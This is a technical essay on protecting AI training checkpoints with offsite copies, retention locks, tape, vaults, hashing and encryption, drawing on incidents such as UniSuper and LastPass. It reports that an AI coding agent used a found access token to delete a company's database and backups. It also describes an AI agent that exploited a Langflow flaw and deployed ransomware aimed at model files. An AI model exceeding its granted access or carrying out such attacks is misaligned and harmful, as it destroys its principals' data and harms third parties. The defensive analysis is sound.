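A developer with a slow or restricted link may want to send less than 14 TB each time. Sending only what has changed since the last copy works very well for 16-bit weights, because they often don't change in a single step. The common 16-bit format has only about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, for example, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart. If each update moves a weight by 0.000001, every update changes the 32-bit copy, but it takes about 120 updates in the same direction to move the 16-bit copy to the next value.

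Developers already use this in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. The training machines must repeatedly send new weights to the machines that generate the answers. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that about 99% of the updates in one step vanish when the software rounds the weights to 16 bits. Sending only the rest cut traffic more than a hundredfold, and the receivers rebuilt exactly the same weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports reductions of 60 to 101 times for models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Some systems of this kind already work over long-distance networks, according to an overview in *AReaL-DTE* (2026). A hundredfold reduction would cut the transfer for the illustrative run's 2 TB of weights to 20 GB, which a 100 Gb/s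 link carries in about two seconds.

But these savings apply only to the 16-bit weights, which are 2 of the 14 bytes. Each step adds a new gradient to the optimizer's averages, so nearly all of their 32-bit values change. The savings also depend on the very low learning rates of reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues found that 15% of the 16-bit weights changed in a single step early in the training of GPT-2 Medium, a small, older language model.

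Their method stores one bit per weight to show whether it changed, followed by the new values of those that did. If a fraction f of the weights changed, the file needs 1/8 + 2f bytes per weight instead of 2. With 15% changed, that is 0.425 bytes, which makes the file nearly five times smaller. The sixteenfold reduction in the paper's abstract is the maximum, which the method would reach only if no weights changed. In a later stage of training, the files stayed more than eight times smaller for ten steps after a full copy. The method saves nothing if more than 93.75% of the weights have changed. Most weights probably change over a day of pretraining, so the method would do little to shrink a daily copy.

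Recorded gradients have a similar limit. In *TierCheck*'s test with a 20-billion-parameter model, the records for 50 steps took up half as much space as a full checkpoint, so those for 100 steps would take up as much as a full one. If the illustrative run took a step every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour, sending all the gradient records would use more of the link than sending a full checkpoint every hour. The records are also approximate, because the system keeps only about the largest 1% of the values in each big table of gradients. Han and colleagues checked the effect on the final result with a 124-million-parameter model, which ended with a slightly lower loss than an undisturbed run. They did not repeat this check on a large model.

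A file of changes also depends on an earlier full copy and often on every file in between. If one of them is damaged, all the later ones may be useless. A developer that sends changes should still send a full copy regularly and keep each one as long as any later file depends on it.

Ordinary lossless compression avoids this dependence. *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (Waddington and Constantinescu, 2025) studies byte grouping, which puts the first bytes of all the numbers together, then the second bytes, and so on. The first bytes tend to resemble each other, so a general compression program can shorten them. Peng and colleagues cite a reduction of up to 21.9% from byte grouping on models such as GPT-2. The developer has to compress the files before encrypting them, because encrypted data looks random and hardly compresses.

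Storing the optimizer files less precisely saves more space but may harm the resumed run. Peng and colleagues sort the 32-bit values into up to 16 groups of similar size and store each value as an 8-bit number within its group. In theory this makes the files 2.7 times smaller, although the paper's headline figure is 2. When they resumed GPT-2 Medium from such a checkpoint, they measured an impact of about 4.5% on the loss. A lasting difference of that size would be a serious setback for an expensive model, though they call it small. They also warn that with more extreme methods, which shrink checkpoints up to 70 times, the loss can jump when training resumes and take hundreds or thousands of steps to recover. In that case, the developer might do just as well to send only the weights and warm up the optimizer again.

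| Daily offsite copy of the illustrative run | Size | Upload at 100 Gb/s | Effect on resumed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 14 TB | 23 minutes | None |
| Without the 16-bit weights | 12 TB | 20 minutes | None |
| Everything, with 21.9% lossless compression | 11 TB | 18 minutes | None |
| Exact 16-bit weights, optimizer files at half size | 8 TB | 13 minutes | About 4.5% on the loss in one small test |
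| 16-bit weights alone | 2 TB | 200 seconds | Rough restart while the averages refill |

On a fast link, the lossy method saves about seven minutes a day compared with leaving out the 16-bit weights, which does not justify any risk to a run that costs $10 million a day. On a slow or restricted link, a better compromise may be to send a full checkpoint once a day and the 16-bit weights alone several times in between. After a disaster, the developer could choose between a smooth restart from the older full copy and a rougher one from the newer weights.

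### How often a copy is worth sending

The illustrative run has a 2% chance of losing its site. If the loss is equally likely at any time during the 100 days, it happens on average after 50 days, when the developer has spent $500 million on training. Without an offsite copy, the expected loss is 2% of that, or $10 million. With regular copies, the developer loses only the training since the latest complete one:

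expected loss = chance of losing the site × cost per day × (half the interval between copies + upload time)

The interval and the upload time are both in days. The table includes only the cost of repeating the training, not the upload time.

| Offsite copies | Average training lost | Expected loss | Copies over the run | Gain per additional copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 days | $10 million | 0 | – |
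| Weekly | 3.5 days | $700,000 | 14 | $660,000 |
| Daily | 12 hours | $100,000 | 100 | $7,000 |
| Hourly | 30 minutes | about $4,000 | 2,400 | $42 |

Weekly copies remove 93% of the expected loss, and daily copies remove 99%. Going from daily to hourly copies reduces the expected loss by another $96,000 but requires 2,300 more copies. That saves about $42 per extra 14 TB copy, so the change is worthwhile only if sending and storing the data costs less than about $3 per terabyte.

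The share of the loss that remains is the interval between copies divided by the length of the run, so a daily copy of a 100-day run leaves 1%, whatever the chance of a disaster or the price of computing. If each lost day also cost the developer $90 million in delay, all the amounts in the table would be ten times as high. Hourly copies would then be worth nearly $1 million more than daily ones, but the first regular copies would still bring almost all of the benefit.

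An offsite copy would be worth even more if an attacker waited until the model was nearly finished, because a loss on the last day would cost $1 billion instead of the average $500 million. The expected loss would rise to $20 million without a copy but stay at about $100,000 with daily copies.

Upload time matters most for frequent copies. Over a 100 Gb/s link, a checkpoint is 23 minutes old by the time it fully arrives, which adds about $3,000 to the expected loss. That is negligible for daily copies, but it raises the expected loss for hourly copies to about $7,000. On a 10 Gb/s link, the upload adds $32,000 and is too slow for hourly full copies. Even sending full copies back to back would leave an expected loss of about $49,000.

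Uploads must also not slow training. A 1% slowdown over the whole run would cost $10 million, as much as the expected loss with no offsite copy. One second of training costs about $116, so pausing the chips for even half a second to make an additional hourly copy would cost more than the $42 the copy is worth. The uploader should use checkpoints that the cluster has already saved for its own recovery, and it should slow down whenever it competes with training for network or storage capacity.

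Money spent on hourly copies may be better spent on protecting the backup from events that destroy the training site. If a quarter of those events also destroy the backup, as in the earlier example, the developer still faces an expected loss of about $2.5 million, however often it sends copies. Moving the backup out of reach of those events would be worth about 26 times as much as going from daily to hourly copies.

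Being able to send an extra copy at short notice is more useful than a fixed hourly schedule, because some disasters come with a warning, such as a war nearby, a rising flood or the failure of a neighboring building. Between the two zone failures in the United Arab Emirates, a developer with daily copies and a 100 Gb/s link could have sent a fresh checkpoint in 23 minutes. To do this under pressure, staff need a tested command and permission to use the link's full capacity.

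### Which old copies to keep

The latest copy is the best one after a fire, but not if something went wrong with the training itself. An and colleagues report memory errors that the chips' error correction missed, some of which made the loss explode or stopped the model from improving. A bug in the training data can do less obvious damage, which the team may not notice for weeks. Every copy made in that time contains the damage, so the developer needs an older one.

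Keeping all 100 daily copies of the illustrative run would take 1,400 TB. A thinning schedule needs much less space because it keeps recent copies close together and older ones further apart. One simple version has three rules:

- keep every daily copy for seven days
- keep the copy from every seventh day for 35 days
- keep the copy from every 28th day until the run ends

On day 100, the developer would have the copies from days 94 to 100, then those from days 91, 84, 77 and 70, and those from days 56 and 28. These 13 copies take up 182 TB. If the team discovers on day 100 that a bug has been damaging the model since day 80, it goes back to day 77 and repeats 23 days of training instead of 20. If the bug dates from day 50, the latest clean copy is from day 28, and the team repeats 72 days instead of 50. The schedule therefore adds at most a few days of repeated training for problems noticed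 within a few weeks, but can add weeks for older ones. This is reasonable if the team tests the model often, because it will then catch most problems early.

The days in these rules should be days of training, not calendar days, so that deletions stop when the run does. The software should also ignore incomplete copies when it applies the rules. Otherwise, a week of failed uploads could cause it to delete the last usable checkpoint. If the storage locks each copy against deletion for a fixed time, the lock has to expire before the software can delete the copy.

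Researchers who study how a model learns often want the opposite pattern. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) used checkpoints saved every 100 steps at the start of training, every 500 steps after step 10,000 and every 2,000 steps after step 50,000, because the early changes were of most interest. A developer that wants both kinds of checkpoint should keep them in separate collections. The research collection may need only the weights, and it doesn't have to be stored at the distant site.

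## Copies that cannot be altered or deleted

A second site protects a checkpoint against fire and war, but not against a mistaken or malicious command. If the second site holds a live replica, a deletion or faulty save at the first site reaches it within moments. Damage from ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so its operator can demand payment for the key, spreads the same way. The developer therefore needs at least one copy that nobody, including its own administrators, can change or delete for a set time.

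### Deletions that reach every copy

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, lost both of its duplicate systems to a single deletion in May 2024. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google's staff had left one field blank when they set up part of the fund's cloud system. The software treated the blank as a one-year term and deleted everything when the year ended, without notifying anyone. UniSuper said the duplicates were in two "geographies", but according to Google's later review, they were in two zones of one region. The fund recovered with the help of separate backups, some with another provider and some in Google's ordinary file storage in the same region. Those in Google's storage survived because the deletion applied to a different service.

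In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database by using an access token it had found on the company's machine to delete a storage volume at Railway, a cloud hosting company. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that Railway allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but deletions made through its programming interface took effect at once. The customer could no longer see the backups either. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the customer complained that the backups were stored on the same volume as the live data. Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway later recovered the data and now delays every deletion by 48 hours.

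The token gave the agent access to the customer's whole account, far more than its task required. A training cluster has a similar weakness because the programs that clean up old checkpoints need permission to delete files. If that permission also covers the offsite copies, one mistake can delete every copy.

### Ransomware written for AI models

In July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported ransomware designed to destroy AI models. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes the program, ENCFORGE, which searches for about 180 file types, including the usual formats for checkpoints, finished weights and training data. ENCFORGE encrypts only parts of each file, which is enough to make it unusable and much faster than encrypting all of it.

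An AI agent that Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER carried out the attack. It got in by exploiting a flaw in an outdated installation of Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on language models. The flaw had been public for more than a year. When the agent's first attempt to install the ransomware failed, it wrote and corrected a series of scripts and had a working method in less than five and a half minutes.

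Clark found no sign that the attacker stole any data, and ENCFORGE cannot send files over a network. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* notes that most ransomware groups also threaten to publish what they have taken. A backup would have been enough against ENCFORGE, but it cannot stop a group from publishing stolen data.

Sysdig estimates that it costs $75,000 to $500,000 to rebuild a fine-tuned model, an existing model that a company has trained further for its own purposes. The illustrative run costs $500,000 every 72 minutes. Clark also writes that companies often cannot restore encrypted models from backups. This seems overstated, because a model file can be restored like any other file, and the victim loses only the work done since the last backup. Clark's own advice includes keeping offline or immutable snapshots of models.

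Sysdig sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about such attacks. The case did not involve a frontier laboratory, and Clark names no victim. The agent had read text planted on the machine, which suggests the machine may have been a decoy. But the method would work on any shared storage the attacker could write to, and one run of ENCFORGE encrypts every model it finds there. At a laboratory, the uploader might then send the encrypted files to the distant site as the day's new checkpoint.

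### How a retention lock works

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies from five countries, recommends using an immutable backup system, depending on what the AI system requires, so that nobody can change the stored objects, "especially log data". This advice is one sentence long, and the guidance is for organizations that run models built by others, so it leaves the details of protecting a training run to the developer.

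Amazon's S3 storage service, for example, can lock files, but the customer first has to turn on versioning, according to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*. S3 then keeps the old version of a file whenever someone saves a new one under the same name. An ordinary deletion only adds a marker that hides the file. To remove the data, a user has to request permanent deletion of a specific version.

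The lock is a date attached to each version, and S3 blocks permanent deletion of the version before that date. Suppose the example developer sends a checkpoint on day 40 and locks it for 30 days. On day 45, ransomware encrypts the local file, and the uploader sends the encrypted file under the same name. The distant site now holds both versions. The newer one is useless, but the team can restore the version from day 40, which nobody can permanently delete before day 70.

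How firm the lock is depends on the type the customer chooses:

| Type of lock | When it normally ends | Who can end it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | On the set date | Users with a special permission |
| Compliance mode | On the set date | Nobody, short of closing the whole account |
| Legal hold | When someone removes it | It has no date; any user with the right permission can remove it |

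In compliance mode, even the root user, who has full control of the account, cannot shorten the lock. Users with permission can extend it. HPE's *Object Lock* describes the same two modes in another large supplier's storage software.

In governance mode, an administrator with the special permission can delete a locked checkpoint like any other file through AWS's web console, which includes the override in its requests automatically. An intruder with the administrator's password can do the same. Compliance mode is therefore better for a copy meant to survive an intrusion, but a lock period entered by mistake can't be shortened. A developer who types 1,000 days instead of 100 has to pay for the storage until the lock ends. AWS suggests testing lock periods in governance mode first, and it lets customers set a maximum.

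S3 also offers an event hold, which suits training runs. A file under this hold stays locked indefinitely. When someone releases the hold, a preset countdown begins, and the file stays locked until the countdown ends. If a developer puts a hold with a 14-day countdown on its checkpoints and then loses its training site, the last good copy won't expire while the developer looks for replacement chips.

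The distant site can lock each file for a week as it arrives, and extend the lock once the checkpoint is complete and its checksums match. Files from a failed upload then take up space for only a week. A full copy also needs a longer lock if later files that record only changes depend on it. *How Immutability Works*, from the backup company Veeam, describes software that extends these locks automatically for most kinds of backup. The software does not extend them for database logs, and Veeam warns that a restore may fail if one of the earlier files has expired.

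### Separate administrators

A lock protects existing copies, but whoever controls the storage account can still turn off locking for future copies or stop accepting them. The account's administrators should therefore be different people from those who run the training cluster, with their own passwords and devices. The training site needs permission only to add files.

*Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests that no customer account should be able to delete backups. For an exceptional deletion, the customer would have to confirm the request through a separate channel agreed in advance, so an intruder would need to break into two systems. The NCSC also recommends alerts for mass deletion requests, changed retention periods and backups that stop arriving. These alerts should reach staff even if the company's own network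 is down.

A delay before deletion, like Railway's 48 hours, helps only if someone notices the deletion before the delay ends. If an intruder deletes a checkpoint on Friday evening, it could be permanently lost by Sunday evening.

### How a locked copy can still be lost

An intruder with the root password cannot delete a copy in compliance mode, but may be able to lock out its owner. AWS's remedy for its own backup vaults is to let a group of people approved in advance open the vault from another account. The NCSC suggests a simpler remedy for any provider, a passphrase on paper that the customer can read out over the phone. An intruder can also make a copy useless by destroying its decryption key, so the key needs its own protection.

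Closing the account removes even compliance locks. AWS gives customers 90 days to reopen a closed account and then deletes its contents. To reopen it, the customer must contact AWS and pay any outstanding bills within 30 days of the closure. After the 90 days, customers also lose access to backups in AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, a product that keeps them in an account owned by AWS and always in compliance mode. Three months should be long enough to notice a closed account, as long as the warning emails go to an address that someone reads and the intruder does not control.

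An intruder can also get around a lock by changing the storage system's clock, because the lock ends on a set date. Moving the clock a year ahead ends every lock with less than a year left. This matters mainly to developers that run their own storage, since cloud customers have no access to the provider's clocks. Many servers get the time over the network. Veeam argues that false time signals pose little danger to a running server, because the usual software rejects large jumps or corrects the clock very slowly. The risk is greater at startup, when some software accepts whatever time it receives.

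Veeam's own product compares clock readings every ten minutes and stops setting or removing locks if the time has shifted by more than 24 hours. Switching a server off for more than a day also triggers this protection, and new backups then stay unlocked until an administrator resets it. NetApp's *Why is there a time difference between system clock and SnapLock Compliance* describes a second clock, used only for locks, that nobody can change once it is running on NetApp's storage hardware. This clock stops during power cuts, so locks last a little longer than planned.

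These locks restrict customers but not the provider. UniSuper lost its duplicates because of a mistake by Google's staff, and such a lock might not have prevented the loss. Locks also don't protect disks from fires or drone attacks.

### Tape and disconnected disks

No command can reach an offline copy, because it isn't connected to a network. The usual medium is magnetic tape. The LTO Program's *LTO-10® TECHNOLOGY*, from the industry group behind the leading tape format, describes current cartridges that hold 30 TB or 40 TB and drives that write up to 400 megabytes a second. HPE sells write-once cartridges, which a drive can't overwrite.

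In 2026, Backupworks' *Tape Media* listed 30 TB cartridges at $267 to $295. Each cartridge holds two full checkpoints of the illustrative run. The table compares tape with cloud storage, which is assumed to cost $20 per terabyte a month.

| | One checkpoint (14 TB) | 100 checkpoints (1,400 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 TB cartridges | 1 | 50 |
| Price of the cartridges | $267 to $295 | about $13,000 to $15,000 |
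| Time to write or read with one drive | 9.7 hours | 41 days |
| Time with four drives | 2.4 hours | 10 days |
| Cloud storage, for comparison | $280 a month | $28,000 a month |

The drives cost thousands of dollars each, but the total is tiny for a run that costs $10 million a day. Tape and Media's *Quantum LTO 10 Ultrium Tape RW Data Cartridge 40TB* lists the 40 TB cartridge at $565, which is more per terabyte. The cartridge would hold only two full checkpoints, or three if the developer leaves out the redundant 16-bit weights. Suppliers advertise capacities of 75 TB and 100 TB for compressed data, but these figures assume the data shrinks to two-fifths of its size, and checkpoints compress far less.

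One drive can keep up with daily copies, since each takes less than ten hours. To write or read faster, the developer can split a checkpoint across four cartridges and use four drives at once. Restoring the model then requires all four cartridges, so losing one makes the copy unusable.

Someone has to take the tape cartridge out of the robotic library and drive it to another site. A cartridge still in the library isn't offline, because the library can load a rewritable cartridge and erase it on command. The tapes need guarding during the drive, because a thief could steal the model on the way.

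After a disaster, fetching the tape might take half a day and reading it another 10 hours. This hardly matters if the developer has to wait weeks for a second cluster, because it can copy the tape to faster storage in the meantime. But if a standby cluster is ready at once, leaving its chips idle for 9.7 hours would waste about $4 million. In that case, the newest copy should be on connected storage, with tape as the last resort.

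Tape cartridges can last for decades in cool, dry storage, far longer than a 100-day training run. A working drive may be harder to find than a readable tape. Backupworks lists its IBM cartridges as suitable only for LTO-10 drives, so the developer should keep a compatible drive at another site.

Disconnected disks are easier to read than tapes because any server can use them. Ordinary hard disks are usually slower than tape drives, and their mechanisms may fail after years on a shelf. Solid-state drives are much faster. Four of them, each writing 3.5 gigabytes a second, could store a 14 TB checkpoint in 17 minutes. They cost many times as much as tape. They can also gradually lose data without power, but this is not a serious problem for a copy that the developer replaces every few weeks.

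Even a weekly tape is worth having. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that an intruder destroys every connected copy during the run. Without an offline copy, such an attack would wipe out an average of $500 million of training, so the expected loss is $500,000. With a weekly tape, the developer would have to repeat an average of 3.5 days of training, and the expected loss falls to $35,000. The 14 cartridges cost about $4,000. The 0.1% is a guess, but even at a tenth of that, the tapes would save more than they cost unless the drives and transport were very expensive.

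### Vaults that connect only to copy

A vault with a copying window is a compromise between tape and permanently connected storage. It is an ordinary storage system at the distant site whose network link is open only while a checkpoint arrives. James L explains the reasoning in *Offline backups in an online world*, a 2019 post for the NCSC. The agency had seen many cases in which ransomware encrypted the original files and then the backups on connected drives and cloud storage. James L recommends connecting a backup only when necessary, and never connecting all of them at once.

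For the illustrative run, the procedure could work as follows:

1. At a set time, a controller inside the vault opens the link.
2. The training site sends the checkpoint to a receiving area, where it can add files but not change or delete any.
3. The controller closes the link, after about 23 minutes on a 100 Gb/s connection.
4. The vault compares the checksums, moves the complete checkpoint to permanent storage and locks it.

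The vault is then connected for less than 2% of the day, or 16% on a 10 Gb/s link. The controller has to be at the vault, because if the training site's administrators could open the link, so could an intruder who had stolen their passwords.

A short window gives little protection against an intruder, who may already be inside the training cluster and can wait for the next one. While the link is open, the vault is safe only if the training site can add files and do nothing else. A second vault helps if that restriction fails. If one vault opens on even days and the other on odd days, an attack through an open link can reach only one of them. The other vault's copy is a day older, so using it costs the illustrative developer another $10 million of training.

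Some product names suggest a stronger separation than the product provides. AWS calls its vault "logically air-gapped", but it is separated from the customer's other storage by permissions in AWS's software. The customer can restore from it quickly, without a truck or tape drive. However, a serious flaw in those permissions could expose the vault along with everything else, while a tape cartridge on a shelf would be unaffected.

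### Damaged checkpoints in locked storage

A lock preserves a checkpoint even if it is already corrupted. Files can be damaged on the way to the distant site, or someone may change them on purpose. The developer can detect both with a cryptographic hash, a type of checksum that makes it practically impossible to construct a different file with the same value. A simpler checksum is enough to catch accidental damage, but a skilled attacker can alter a file without changing that checksum.

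For a checkpoint with 14,000 pieces, a list of 32-byte hashes, one per piece, takes up only 448 kilobytes. An attacker who can change both the checkpoint and the list can write new hashes to match the altered checkpoint. The NSA guidance therefore recommends keeping hash values apart from the archived model, in a secure vault or a hardware security module (a device built to protect secret keys).

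The training site digitally signs the list with a private key that only it holds, so anyone with the matching public key can detect a forged list. If each day's list also includes the hash of the previous day's list, nobody can replace an old checkpoint without causing a mismatch in the hashes. The distant site can check the hashes of encrypted pieces without being able to read the model. In later guidance, the NSA and its partners also recommend signatures for revisions of AI data, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* (2025).

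The team should check a checkpoint's signature before loading it, because some checkpoint formats can contain programs as well as numbers. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes a flaw in a widely used collection of image models. Because of the flaw, opening a malicious checkpoint could run an attacker's code. An intruder could use such a file to get into the second site during a recovery.

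A signature proves where a checkpoint came from, but it doesn't prove that the training was sound. If someone secretly changes the training code, the cluster will produce a damaged model with a valid signature. ByteDance has accused a former intern of this kind of sabotage. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the alleged tampering took place in June and July 2024 and the company dismissed the intern in August. ByteDance said the tampering affected a research project but no official products. It also called rumors of losses in the millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated", according to Mo and Goh (2024), though it is suing for $1.1 million.

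The developer needs a copy from before the tampering began, so the locks must last long enough:

minimum lock = time to discover the tampering + interval between locked copies

The lock period includes the interval between copies because the last clean copy may be almost that old when the tampering begins. If discovery could take 60 days and the developer locks one copy a week, each lock should last 67 days. About ten copies are then under lock at any time, or 140 TB. Locking every daily copy for 61 days would take about 850 TB and save at most six days of repeated training. The developer could still lose two months of training to late discovery, and reducing that loss requires earlier detection rather than longer locks.

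If the storage keeps only the latest ten copies, an intruder can push out every good checkpoint by quickly sending ten bad ones. The NCSC recommends keeping backups for a fixed period instead, so that extra copies take up space but don't displace older ones. An intruder could still run up a large bill. DoiT, a cloud consulting firm, warns that attackers can fill an account with huge files in compliance mode, which the victim can't delete without closing the account.

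### Destroying a model on purpose

A developer may want to delete a copy because tests late in the run show that the model is too dangerous to keep, or because it wants fewer copies that could be stolen once training is over. The NSA guidance recommends immutable backups and, directly below, the "irretrievable deletion" of models and keys at the end of any process that exposes them. It does not explain how to do both with the same copy.

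In compliance mode, the developer must wait for the lock to expire before it can delete a copy. If it decides on day 80 to destroy the model, a copy made on day 79 with a 67-day lock will exist until day 146. Closing the AWS account would take longer, because AWS keeps the contents for 90 days, and would endanger everything else in the account. A dangerous model might therefore remain in storage, where a thief could steal it, for two months after the decision to destroy it.

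Governance mode lets the developer delete a copy immediately, but an intruder with the right password can do the same. The developer can reduce that risk by splitting the power to delete among several people, who confirm the request over a separate channel. Tape avoids much of the conflict because nobody can erase a shelved cartridge over a network, but staff at the site can shred it in minutes, even if it is write-once. If the copy is encrypted, destroying every copy of the key has nearly the same effect as deleting the data, even while the locked files remain.

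For connected storage, an event hold may be the best compromise. It keeps old checkpoints for the whole run, so the countdown doesn't have to cover the 60 days it might take to discover tampering with the training. The countdown only has to be long enough for someone to notice that an intruder has released the hold, and the release should trigger an alert at once. With a 14-day countdown, the model that the developer abandons on day 80 can be deleted on day 94 instead of day 146. A shorter countdown lets the developer delete a dangerous model sooner but leaves less time to stop an intruder who has started the countdown.

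## Encrypting copies and dividing the power to read them

A retention lock stops an intruder from deleting a checkpoint but not from copying it. If the developer encrypts each checkpoint before it leaves the training site, a thief who breaks into the distant site gets 14 terabytes of data that is unreadable without the key. The key is only 32 bytes long, so the developer has something much smaller to guard, but if it loses the key, it can't read the backup either.

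### Two layers of keys

Large backups usually need two kinds of key. A data key encrypts the checkpoint, and a master key encrypts the data key. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* explains this method and recommends AES-256, a standard cipher with 256-bit keys, for the data. A daily backup of the illustrative run would take four steps:

1. A machine at the training site generates a random 256-bit data key.
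2. It encrypts the checkpoint with this key, piece by piece.
3. It sends the data key to a key service, which encrypts it with the master key and sends it back.
4. It uploads the encrypted checkpoint together with the encrypted data key, and erases the readable data key from its memory.

To restore the checkpoint, the developer asks the key service to decrypt the data key, then uses the data key to decrypt the checkpoint. The master key stays inside a hardware security module, which encrypts and decrypts small items on request but never releases it. Google Cloud's service accepts at most 64 kilobytes at a time, so the checkpoint never passes through it.

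Encryption barely slows the upload. A modern processor core can encrypt a few gigabytes a second, so a handful of cores can keep up with a 100 Gb/s link. GCM, the cipher mode that Google Cloud recommends, also detects any change to the encrypted data. It can encrypt only about 64 gigabytes in one operation, but the one-gigabyte pieces suggested earlier are well within that limit. Each piece encrypted with the same key needs a different starting number, because reusing one would weaken the encryption.

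Google Cloud advises generating a new data key for every write. The illustrative run would then have 100 data keys, all encrypted with one master key. A thief who obtained one data key could read only that day's checkpoint, but a single checkpoint from late in the run is all a thief needs.

Cloud providers also encrypt everything they store, and Google Cloud points out that someone who steals its storage devices can't read them without the keys. However, the provider's software automatically decrypts files for any user who has permission to read them, so a stolen password may be enough to read them. If the developer encrypts the checkpoint before uploading it, the storage provider never has a readable copy. Google's *I want to use client-side encryption with a cloud KMS* describes a free software library that automates this encryption.

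### What encryption leaves exposed

Encrypting the backup doesn't protect the weights on the training cluster, where the chips need them in readable form. RAND argues that most uses of a model don't require unrestricted access to all its weights, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that resists copying. Backups are an exception, because the program that makes them has to read every weight. An intruder who controls that program can take the checkpoint before it is encrypted.

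After a disaster, the second site needs readable weights too, so backups don't reduce the risk of theft even when they are encrypted. RAND's table of security controls sensibly recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, but it also lists regular backups as a defense against model theft. This seems mistaken, because a backup helps after a deletion and a thief usually leaves the original in place.

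The key service is another weak point, because an intruder who can get it to decrypt a data key doesn't have to steal the master key. The training site only needs to encrypt, so the developer can deny it permission to decrypt. Someone who takes over the uploader could then read the current state of the model but not the older backups. Restores are rare, so any request to decrypt a backup outside a planned restore or test should trigger an alarm.

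Administrators can often get around such limits. Someone who controls the permissions can grant themselves the right to decrypt, and many companies keep an emergency account that bypasses the normal checks. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes an option to have one account use a key and another manage it, which helps only if no single person controls both. According to the same document, no Google employee can see a customer's unencrypted key, but staff can access backups of the encrypted keys if they give a reason, such as a support ticket, and Google logs the access.

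Developers also make the simple mistake of leaving a readable key beside the data, for example in the backup script. An encrypted data key is safe there as long as the master key that decrypts it is stored elsewhere. Encrypting the master key with another key leaves the same problem, because someone has to store that key too. In *How to Share a Secret*, which introduced the threshold schemes described below, Shamir (1979) writes that "further encryptions change the problem rather than solve it".

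### The LastPass breach

In 2022, a thief stole encrypted backups and the keys to open them from LastPass, a company that stores passwords for millions of people. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later fined the company £1.2 million. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) describes in detail how the thief collected the keys.

LastPass kept its backups in Amazon's S3 storage, encrypted with its own key. It stored that key in encrypted form, so the thief needed three secrets.

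| Secret | Where LastPass kept it | How the thief got it |
|---|---|---|
| The backup key, in encrypted form | With the company's source code | Through a software developer's work laptop |
| The key to decrypt the backup key | In the password vaults of four senior employees | From the vault of one of them, an engineer |
| The access key for Amazon's storage | In the same engineer's vault | With the decryption key |

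LastPass noticed the first theft on 11 August and opened an investigation on 12 August. That day, the thief broke into the engineer's home computer through a known flaw in Plex, a program for streaming films. Malicious software recorded the engineer's master password as they typed it, and a stolen browser cookie got the thief past the second login check. LastPass let its staff open their work vaults on personal devices and link them to their private vaults, so that one password opened both. The ICO based its fine on these two practices.

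LastPass replaced its Amazon access keys between 16 and 18 August. It did not replace the backup key, because it believed the thief had only an encrypted version. Two days later, the thief exported the engineer's vault, and had copied the backups by 22 September. Amazon's monitoring raised an alert on 15 October, more than three weeks after the copying ended. LastPass's security team didn't hear of the alert until 2 November, because staff at LastPass and its sister company were confused about who should deal with it.

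The backups contained names, addresses and phone numbers, which the thief could now read. Most of the contents of the password vaults had another layer of encryption, based on a master password that only the customer knew. The thief could guess master passwords on their own computers with no limit on attempts, so this layer protected only customers with strong passwords.

TRM Labs' *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach* links more than $35 million in stolen cryptocurrency to the breach, including about $7 million from a wave of thefts it identified in September 2025. TRM Labs sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), US investigators concluded that a $150 million theft began with a password from one of the stolen vaults. LastPass says nobody has shown it conclusive evidence of a link, and the ICO found no evidence that the thief had read the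 encrypted contents of the vaults.

An AI developer could make the same mistakes with its checkpoints. LastPass had stored its keys apart from the data, but one engineer had access to everything the thief still needed after the first theft. LastPass wrote in a letter to its customers that the thief had also obtained the "separately-stored decryption key" for another database. Storing a key separately achieves little if the same person has access to both the key and the data. A hardware security module would not have released the key. The thief might still have used the engineer's account to request decryptions, but each request would have left a record, and LastPass could have cut off access at any time.

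Replacing a key after a suspected theft can also be difficult. With two layers of keys, the developer can create a new master key and re-encrypt 100 data keys with it in moments, but this doesn't help if the thief already has the old master key and a copy of the old encrypted data keys. The developer then has to re-encrypt the checkpoints themselves and delete the old versions. Re-encrypting the 13 checkpoints in the thinning schedule would take about five hours at 10 gigabytes a second, but a retention lock would prevent the developer from deleting the old versions. Until the locks expired, the developer could only guard those versions more closely. Google Cloud's automatic key replacement doesn't solve this either, because its main storage service uses the new key only for new files.

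### Losing the key

An encrypted backup can be restored only if both the copy and its key survive. If the only hardware module with the master key is at the training site, a fire there destroys both the original checkpoint and the means of decrypting the copy. A restore test reveals this problem only if the team runs it without access to the training site.

Suppose each site has a 2% chance of being lost during the run, and the key has a 1% chance of being unusable when the developer needs it. The chance of losing the model is then 0.02 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.99), or about 0.06%, compared with 0.04% if the key never fails. That is a modest increase, but storing the key only at the training site would raise the chance to 2%, the same as having no backup.

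Cloud key services make their own backups, but may store them too close to the keys. Google Cloud takes a snapshot of its key database every hour and a full backup every day, and keeps both in the same region as the keys. A customer with all their keys in one region could therefore lose the keys in a disaster like the one in Bahrain, even if the checkpoint was safe on another continent.

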